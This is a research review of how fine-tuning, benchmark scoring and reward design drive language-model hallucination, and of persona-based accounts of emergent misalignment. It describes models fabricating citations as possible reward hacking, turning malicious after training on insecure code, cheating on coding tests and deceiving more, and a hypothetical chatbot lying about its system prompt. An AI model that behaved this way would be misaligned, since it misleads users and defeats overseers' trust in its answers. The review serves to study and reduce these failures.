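In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model now long out of date. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

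To find out which facts the model knew, they first asked it each question using ten prompts, each with four worked examples. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers right | 24% |
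| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer right, some sampled ones right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 right | 36% |

For example, when asked for the capital of Belize's Toledo District, the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan, so the question was MaybeKnown.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of Unknown examples, all with correct answers. They tested it on questions about facts that were not in the training examples, so a drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it had learned in pretraining.

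The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, when it had learned most of the known ones but few of the Unknown ones. At that point the Unknown examples had done almost no harm, since a model trained without them did about equally well. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example and the harm was large. Models trained only on known examples lost very little accuracy between the peak and the fiftieth pass, so long training alone does not explain the harm.

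A simple equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is in per cent, |*D*| is the number of examples, and the two *N*s count the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned. In a set with equal numbers of each, learning every Unknown example should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes, also 4.2 points.

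The damage was greatest when every example was Unknown. Before fine-tuning, the model had answered all the HighlyKnown test questions correctly in every greedy trial. After fine-tuning on only Unknown examples, it answered 95.6% of them correctly at its peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to seven kinds of question absent from the training examples. For instance, training on an example about a place's location could make the model worse at naming an organisation's founder.

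### A habit of guessing or damaged memory

Gekhman and colleagues think the model probably learned to generate answers without basing them on its knowledge. This would support Schulman, but their main experiment doesn't test his prediction directly. He predicted that a model would guess when it didn't know a fact, whereas they found new errors about facts it already knew. The model also could not decline to answer, so they could not measure whether it had become less willing to admit ignorance.

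The errors could also come from damage to facts the model had already stored. Teaching it thousands of new facts requires changing parameters that other facts may depend on. This damage would explain the lost HighlyKnown answers and the harm to unrelated questions, even if the model had not learned a general habit of guessing.

Later work gives some support to both explanations. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learned new facts, it became much more likely to produce words from the learned answers, even in unrelated contexts. A model that has learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County might then give "Hubbard County" as the location of other places. This looks more like an effect of the particular answers learned than a habit of guessing.

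Katie Kang and colleagues (2024) came closer to Schulman's prediction. They found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions imitate the replies to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those examples gave confident facts, the model should hallucinate confident answers, and if they said "I don't know", it should decline.

Other experiments support the practical conclusion. Gekhman and colleagues cite Ghosal and colleagues (2024), who found that models were more accurate after fine-tuning on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Ren and colleagues (2024) got similar results using multiple-choice questions and much shorter training. Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a model became less factual when its example answers came from another model that could look things up. Meta's developers followed the advice for Llama 3 by keeping its example answers consistent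 with what the model had learned in pretraining.

The evidence does not support training only on facts that a model has mastered. Fine-tuning on HighlyKnown examples alone gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for MaybeKnown examples. The MaybeKnown examples seem to have taught the model to produce facts that it could recall only some of the time. *Gradual Learning* (2024) also focuses on partly mastered facts. Because a model learns Unknown examples slowly, a few of them in a short training run may do little harm. The exact numbers come from one model and one kind of short question, so they may not carry over to current models or long answers.

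### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried the remedy Schulman's argument suggests. In a set with equal numbers of known and Unknown examples, they replaced the answers to the Unknown ones with "I don't know". The shares below are calculated from the accuracy and response rates they report.

| Example answers for Unknown questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
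|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts, at the peak | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Correct facts, after 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know", at the peak | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know", after 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, and the model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% throughout the longer training. Either explanation of the earlier harm fits this result, because the new examples taught the model to decline and gave it no new facts to store.

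Correct answers fell too, by 7 points at the peak. The model would have got almost none of the Unknown questions right anyway, so nearly all the lost answers were to questions it knew something about. It probably declined some that it could have answered, even though the researchers had checked every "I don't know" example against the model's own knowledge. Unchecked examples would probably make it decline more of them.

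Checking what a model knows takes a lot of computation. The researchers needed more than 15 million answers, at 170 per question, and the resulting labels apply only to PaLM 2-S. Schulman proposed using fine-tuning to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

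## Rewards for guessing and rewards for abstaining

Schulman's proposal to use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to express uncertainty can work only if the scoring rule sometimes gives "I don't know" a better score than a guess, and most scoring rules don't. Under plain accuracy, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a model is 60% confident in a date, its expected score is 0.6 for giving the date and zero for declining. Even a birthday guessed at random is right once in 365 times, so guessing scores about 0.003 points on average, which is still more than declining.

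Kalai and colleagues prove that on any test that marks every answer right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know", declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right.

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two models with identical knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 70 questions out of 100, and the second guesses at the other 30 and gets three right. The guessing model ranks higher on a leaderboard, with 73 points to 70, even though it made 27 false statements and the other model made none.

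### Putting a price on errors

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

With *p* at 60% and a penalty of 3 points, this is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline and take zero. Answering pays only if the expression is above zero, which means that

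$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

where *t* is the confidence at which answering and declining are worth the same.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold *t* | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A tiny penalty for errors is enough to discourage random guessing at birthdays. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores worse on average than abstaining once the penalty exceeds 1/364 of a point. Higher penalties also discourage educated guesses.

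A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, then subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*L*, where *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). With a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3.

No single penalty for errors suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, so they propose "open rubrics", which put the marking rule in the question itself. Penalties for errors are an old idea, but test designers have usually applied them to language models after the model has answered, when it can no longer adjust. If the model is given the rule beforehand, it can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

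### What the leading tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten tests behind four prominent leaderboards, which covered tasks such as science questions, mathematics, following instructions and repairing software. Nine of the tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to replies that don't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to fair replies with some problems, such as hallucinations. A reply containing a hallucination could therefore still score higher than an admission of uncertainty.

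Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, also reports a calibration error for each model. This doesn't measure hallucination, because even a perfectly calibrated model can make up people's birthdays.

The survey is good evidence about what popular tests reward. The claim that these tests keep models guessing is an inference from the fact that developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods. Some developers have begun to count errors separately. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety and performance, includes a net score that subtracts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues prefer this kind of score to plain accuracy, but it still rewards guessing whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

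Tests of two small OpenAI models illustrate how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues gave o4-mini and its successor, GPT-5-mini, the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. They first gave the models no marking rule, then told them to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty.

| Share of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
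| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

When no rule is stated, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without a rule came from abstaining more often.

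The results of telling GPT-5-mini to guess also show that it had chosen well which questions to decline. It attempted additional questions amounting to about 62% of the full set, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

### Four models that knew the penalty

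The main experiment by Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method is the consistency check described earlier, in which a model declines unless its two answers to a question agree. The researchers ran the experiment in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again using SimpleQA. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

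| Model | No rule stated, errors free | Told that errors are free | Told that errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every score for ordinary accuracy (the first column) but raises every score under the open rubrics. A developer who wanted a high place on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would leave the check out, even though it cut Grok 4's wrong answers from about 47% of questions to 15%.

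The small gains in the middle column come from a second attempt, not from abstention. Declining to answer is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers used a different prompt there, which had the model pick the better of its two answers.

The first two columns also show that, without the check, permission to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by nine points and barely changed the others', which suggests that only Claude had been withholding answers.

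Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points. Replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too many that they were likely to get wrong.

This experiment changed how finished models were scored, but it did not train or select any model under the new rule. It therefore gives developers a reason to adopt the check but does not show that models would hallucinate less if tests changed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to respect stated penalties in tests and still guess in conversation.

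### What right-or-wrong rewards do to confidence

A training reward that marks answers right or wrong creates the same incentive as a test, but more directly. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reprints an early example of reinforcement learning changing a model's calibration, from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before this training and matched it less closely afterward. GPT-4 is an old model, but the six open models described earlier also lost calibration in tuning.

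The loss of calibration does not necessarily come from the right-or-wrong reward itself. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an already tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with an ordinary reward for correct answers. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model's accuracy rose from 29% to 36% after training, and the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 63 to 56 points.

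The model's calibration error seems to have fallen because its answers became more accurate, while its confidence hardly changed. For a consistently overconfident model, calibration error is roughly average confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy to calibration error gives an estimate of average confidence. That estimate is about 92% both before and after training. The reward gave the model no incentive to lower its stated confidence.

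### Training a model to state its chances

Wu and colleagues wanted a model that answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the user. Their first attempt put an open rubric into training. Each prompt stated a threshold *t*, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{for "I don't know"} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

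This failed. The model declined about as often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too often even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues think the changing thresholds made the training signal too noisy. The model may also have learned general caution from a few examples with large penalties, since the penalty for an error rises from 1 point at a threshold of 50% to 99 points at 99%.

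Their second method removes the threshold from the prompt. The model gives an answer together with a confidence *p*, and ordinary software can later withhold any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. To get a reward for the stated confidence, Wu and colleagues averaged a rescaled version of the first reward over all thresholds. The result is

$$R = 2pv - p^2 = v - (p-v)^2$$

where *v* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right-hand version shows what the reward does: it pays a point for being correct and deducts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome.

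If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states a confidence of *p*, its average reward is 1.2*p* − *p*², which is highest when it states 60%.

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

Understating confidence by 30 points lowers the average reward as much as overstating it by 30. Greater accuracy still raises the reward, because a model that states its true chance *q* of being correct earns *q*² on average. The table below compares the results on BeyondAIME. Discrimination is again the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one.

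| Model | Accuracy if it answers everything | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29% | 63 points | 72% |
| Trained with the right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 56 points | 79% |
| Trained with the confidence reward | 40% | 18 points | 90% |
| GPT-5, asked to state its confidence | 68% | 16 points | 71% |

Training on confidence did not make the small model less accurate, and the model became much better than GPT-5 at telling its own correct answers from its wrong ones. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it had trained for this task on similar material and GPT-5 had only received a prompt. GPT-5 also solved far more of the problems.

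The number of correct answers a user loses depends on the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the model trained on confidence either gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one on 78% of the problems, and on the other 22% it withheld a correct answer or gave a wrong one. The 78% figure compares with 39% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. That was barely more than the model's accuracy, because its confidence was so high that the threshold withheld almost none of its wrong answers.

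### Paying directly for "I don't know"

A simpler method gives abstention a fixed reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a correct answer} \\ r & \text{for "I don't know"} \\ -1 & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

and trained models with several values of *r*. Answering is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so it pays only when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. The researchers tested two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions with four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option.

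| *r* | Break-even confidence | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row shows the expected result. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by declining to answer when *r* is −0.5, and neither model declined.

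With *r* at 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. It had originally been right on about 47% of the questions, so answering them all would have earned an average of −0.06, compared with 0.3 for declining them all. Qwen, which was originally right on 67.5%, kept answering most questions, and 82% of its answers were correct.

Before this training, with the same option to decline, Qwen got 65% of questions right and 27% wrong. Training with the highest reward lowered both shares by about 17 points. This was better than declining at random, which would have lost more than two correct answers for each error avoided. But with *r* at 0, Qwen made as many errors as before training, and its share of correct answers was about ten points lower. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, which is a generous reading of these figures. Their test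 set also had only around 100 questions, so a share near 50% could be off by about ten points either way.

Granite replied "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training, and to none after training with *r* at −0.25. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model produces, so a response that almost never occurs has little chance of becoming more common.

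To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on medical questions, with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on mathematics with *r* at −0.5, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. Before any training, it had got 54% wrong. In another version, they used "I don't know" as the example answer only for questions the model had got wrong, which is closer to what follows from Schulman's argument. This version did worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. They attribute this to the model answering "I don't know" too often after this fine-tuning, about 60% of the time, and never recovering.

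Neither version compares well with the run in which Granite never declined. That model got 66% right and 34% wrong, so it made no more errors than the version with checked examples and gave three times as many correct answers. Getting better at mathematics reduced its errors as much as abstaining reduced those of the version with checked examples.

### Fabricated citations

Invented references, a familiar kind of hallucination, offer a way to test the incentive argument. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asks whether models fabricate citations because they lack the real ones or because training has favoured answers that look well sourced. The second would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi preregistered the study, publishing his hypotheses and planned analyses before running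 any model.

He wrote 900 questions about American case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but rarely cited works, and a third had no real work to cite. He put them to twelve open models from three families. Each family had a base model and versions saved after three successive stages of tuning. Every model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program could not confirm.

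Naboulsi reasoned that a model is unlikely to produce the right citation for an obscure work or a non-existent one. If missing knowledge fully explained fabrication, the model should behave similarly in both cases. If rewards were responsible, he expected tuning to increase fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation exists and the incentive to supply one is greatest.

Tuning increased fabrication, but not in the predicted pattern. For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 5% in base models to 57% in the final versions. It rose about as steeply for well-known works and somewhat less steeply for non-existent ones. Adding three models raised the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size from 73% to 83%, but the predicted pattern still did not appear.

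The prompts had a clearer effect.

| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation | No instruction about sources | Asked for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9% | 1% |
| Tuned models | 34% | 74% |

Longer answers have more room for citations, so one prompt called for a thorough answer of similar length but didn't mention sources. Tuned models fabricated citations in 45% of those answers, compared with 74% when the prompt requested citations, so length explains only part of the increase.

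The base models with low figures rarely cited anything, and one included a citation in only 5% of its answers, so the low figures are not a sign of honesty. But another base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated in 48% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 72% when asked for citations.

To see what a careless grader would reward, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features, such as the number of citations and the plausibility of their format, without telling it which citations were real. On a family of models not used in its training, the program scored the tuned model's answer higher than the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance, so the program was mostly rewarding quantity. A training process that counted sources without checking them would favour models that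 fabricate more.

The study does not show that real developers' rewards did this. Naboulsi observed released models and never changed a reward, and he acknowledges that obedience could explain the same results, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked for two, even if it has to make them up. The timing is also evidence against rewards as the cause. The odds of fabrication were already ten times those of base models after fine-tuning on example answers and seventeen times after preference tuning, and the last stage did not raise them further. Example answers with confident citations could teach a model to make up citations, as Schulman argued for facts in general.

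However, the failed prediction is weak evidence against the incentive account. A model that could not tell an obscure work from an invented one would respond to the incentive the same way in both cases. The two explanations are also compatible. Missing knowledge explains why a model cannot give the real citation, and an incentive would explain why it gives a false one anyway.

The differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates. Naboulsi labelled all the citations in the validation samples himself, and in the larger sample his system found 78% of the fabricated ones. Partway through the study, the reviewing model became more likely to label citations as fabricated, although he found no clear sign that this affected some prompts or stages of tuning more than others. The study covers no commercial models.

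### When the confidence itself is wrong

Penalizing errors helps only if a model can tell, at least roughly, which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Critics can object that a hallucinating model can't do this. If it is 95% confident in a false birthday, it will give the date under any of the penalties in the first table.

The objection is much stronger when a model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right than when the model is too confident overall but still ranks its answers correctly. Suppose a model of the second kind is right 45% of the time when it claims 75% confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, it will answer at that level and lose 1.2 points on average, but training can correct this by teaching it to claim less confidence. That correction can't help a model whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, because no threshold separates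 its good answers from its bad ones. It can only answer everything or decline everything.

Some leading models of 2025 came close to this second case when asked how sure they were. In tests by Wu and colleagues on SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 55% of the time, but its calibration error implies that its stated confidence averaged nearly 100%. Its discrimination was 56%, compared with 50% for chance. GPT-5's discrimination was 84%, so this was not a general limit on large models.

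A model that states its confidence poorly may still have usable information about whether its answers are right. The consistency check, which does not use a stated percentage, removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, a later model in the same line. Signals of familiarity inside the network are another possible source of this information. Naboulsi found that a simple classifier reading the internal state of one small model gave a fabricated citation a higher score than a real one 89% of the time.

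Rewards can improve a model's confidence estimates as well as make use of them. The training by Wu and colleagues used only mathematics, but it raised discrimination on SimpleQA from 56% to 70%, as well as raising it to 90% on mathematics. However, the model answered only 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and its calibration error implies that its average confidence was still about 50%. With a penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, it would have answered many questions that it had almost no chance of getting right.

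Errors that a model makes consistently are the hardest for any of these methods to prevent. After the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro was still wrong on about 9% of the questions because it had given the same wrong answer twice. At a penalty of 9 points, those errors would subtract 0.81 points per question, more than the 0.61 it gained from correct answers. Imitative falsehoods are also likely to pass the check, since a model that has learned a superstition from thousands of documents may repeat it on every run with high confidence. Penalties in training can reduce these errors if the grader has the right answer, but a grader with the same misconception would reward them.

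## Whether tuning changes what a model imitates or only how often

Training a chatbot with penalties for errors and examples of "I don't know" can make it guess less often. This training might remove the tendency to guess, or it might only make the tendency less likely to appear. If the tendency remains, it can return in situations the developers never tested.

The argument that tuning leaves it there has four steps:

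1. Pretraining gives a model a repertoire of personas, including careless and malicious ones.
2. Each example in tuning acts as evidence about which persona is speaking.
3. This evidence lowers the odds of unwanted personas but does not remove them from the repertoire.
4. Unusual contexts or unusual training data can therefore bring them back.

Marks and colleagues, whose persona selection model covers the first two steps, call the strict form of this view "fine-tuning = conditioning". On this view, a tuned model still only predicts text, and tuning changes only the probabilities it assigns to different kinds of speaker. They think this claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

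### Insecure code

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) made the idea of examples as evidence well known. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment's training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow task to harmful behaviour in general is called emergent misalignment.

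According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. The educational version shows that flawed code alone is not enough to produce the effect. A programmer who slips a flaw into a stranger's program without warning may well be malicious, while one who supplies a flawed program for a class probably isn't.

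Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time and tested it with 44 prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on wrong answers in any field made the model misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

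Rewards had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that favoured inaccurate answers, and misalignment increased as training went on. A reward is a number, so it carries much less information than a written example. They suggest it was enough because the model already had a representation of malicious behaviour. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona.

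Later work found that the effect extends to factual questions but is far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its failure rate on TruthfulQA by 19.5 percentage points, although the test has nothing to do with programming. The researchers also trained each of 12 open models twice, with sizes from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times, and six never did. The four-step argument predicts the direction of the change but doesn't explain why it was so small in most models.

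*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found some regularity in how far a persona spreads. The researchers measured how often fine-tuned models showed a persona on the subject of their training and on other subjects. They plotted the two rates against each other, using a standard transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, and the points lay close to a straight line. A line fitted to some of the models also predicted the rates of a model left out of the fit. The median R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.67 for an unsafe persona and 0.94 for a sycophantic one, which flatters the user.

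A developer could use such a line to forecast how far a persona will spread, but only after deciding which persona to look for. The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. Unsafe behaviour generally spread more when they trained only early layers than when they trained only late ones. What a model learns from its examples therefore depends on how developers train it as well as on what the examples imply about the speaker.

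### Old names for birds

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Marks and colleagues report that it then said the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Archaic bird names suggest when the speaker lived, though they imply nothing about the number of states. The training apparently moved the model towards imitating a speaker from the nineteenth century, which changed its answer about the number of states as well as its bird names.

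This kind of false answer is hard to foresee. An old name for a bird is not an error, so a developer checking the training examples for truth could have approved all of them. The usual remedy of adding correct facts might not help either, since the model had probably learned the current number of states but answered as someone who didn't know it.

Marks and colleagues make a related prediction that rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" about facts it has learned might make it less honest elsewhere. They apply the same reasoning to a chatbot whose developers want it to keep its system prompt secret. The developers could train it to reply that it has no such prompt, or that it can't discuss the matter. Both replies protect the secret, but the false one is evidence for a persona that is willing to lie. They offer this prediction as a consequence of their theory and report no experiment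 on it.

### The same answers under a different instruction

If an example's effect depends on what it implies about the speaker, changing the request should change the effect even when the answer stays the same. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these examples also answered ordinary requests in Spanish and capitals.

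They then trained on the same answers with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." added to each example. When they removed that prompt for testing, the model replied in English but still often wrote in capitals. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish and almost never wrote in capitals. They call the method inoculation prompting.

Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples also reduced emergent misalignment, with far fewer malicious answers to other questions. The models still wrote insecure code without that prompt, so they had learned the narrow habit without most of the broader change. A prompt that described a coding assistant but did not mention flaws did not have this effect.

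An invented calculation shows how this fits the idea of examples as evidence. Suppose a malicious programmer puts a flaw into half of all programs and a helpful one into 1%. An unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by

$$\frac{0.5}{0.01} = 50$$

If the instructions call for flawed code, both programmers write it about 95% of the time. The ratio is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the example is no evidence of which of them wrote it.

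Tan and colleagues favour an explanation without personas, in which fine-tuning changes a model more when the example answers are improbable. If the instruction has already made Spanish words probable, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

To test whether an instruction works by drawing out the trait, they first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The words "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A second name, which they had linked to capital letters, had a weaker effect. Wichers and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, report in their own *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that the more strongly an instruction draws out a trait before training, the more it tends to limit how much training increases the trait. In one case, training with the instruction reduced the trait.

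The two explanations agree about most cases, because an instruction that makes an answer probable also makes it uninformative about the speaker. Both have more trouble with a result from Tan and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 on harmless answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. This training made the model somewhat misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow picked up malign intent from the examples, but among people, odd taste in music is poor evidence of malice. Another possibility is that training on any consistent departure from the Assistant's usual answers weakens the Assistant and makes other personas more likely.

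Example answers that contain facts a model lacks can teach it to guess, and inoculation might also help with this. If the instruction were to guess, a confident answer would be weaker evidence that the Assistant always has an answer. Tan and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), in whose work a similar use of prompts could, in principle, reduce hallucination.

Inoculation does not erase the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, including one with no instruction to be misaligned, could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. They could not fully explain this.

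### Traits that tuning leaves in the network

The internal states of models provide more direct evidence that unwanted traits survive tuning. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues experimented on two small tuned models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like the Assistant Axis, each trait's persona vector is the difference between two average internal states, here one from replies that show the trait and one from replies that do not.

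Three of the traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Adding the hallucination vector to a model's internal state made the model invent information. The vectors also became active before a reply began, so they could be used to some extent to predict how the model was about to behave.

Training could move a model along several of these directions at once. Fine-tuning models on wrong answers to mathematics problems made them more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed the changes but made the models less capable. Adding the unwanted vectors during training and removing them afterwards worked better, largely preventing the changes with little or no loss of ability. This resembles inoculation prompting, since in both methods the developers supply the trait themselves, so there is less pressure for the model to learn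 it.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to search real conversations for examples that would make a model worse if it were trained on them. Some that promoted hallucination looked harmless, such as replies to requests that left out necessary details. A model that answers such a request has to supply the missing details, so training on the reply may teach it to make things up.

These results show that a tuned model can still produce the behaviour, but not how likely it is to do so in normal use. Adding a vector may put the network into a state that no real conversation would produce.

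Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o when training made it misaligned. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million in their sparse autoencoder, whose activity had increased most. They strengthened these one at a time and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

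Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature did increase factual errors. A model can therefore give false answers because it has shifted towards imitating a speaker who is joking, without becoming malicious. Training on cheating seems to generalize differently. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on coding problems, and these models scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment but hallucinated and deceived more often.

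The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the test. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A persona can apparently become more likely before an ordinary test detects the change.

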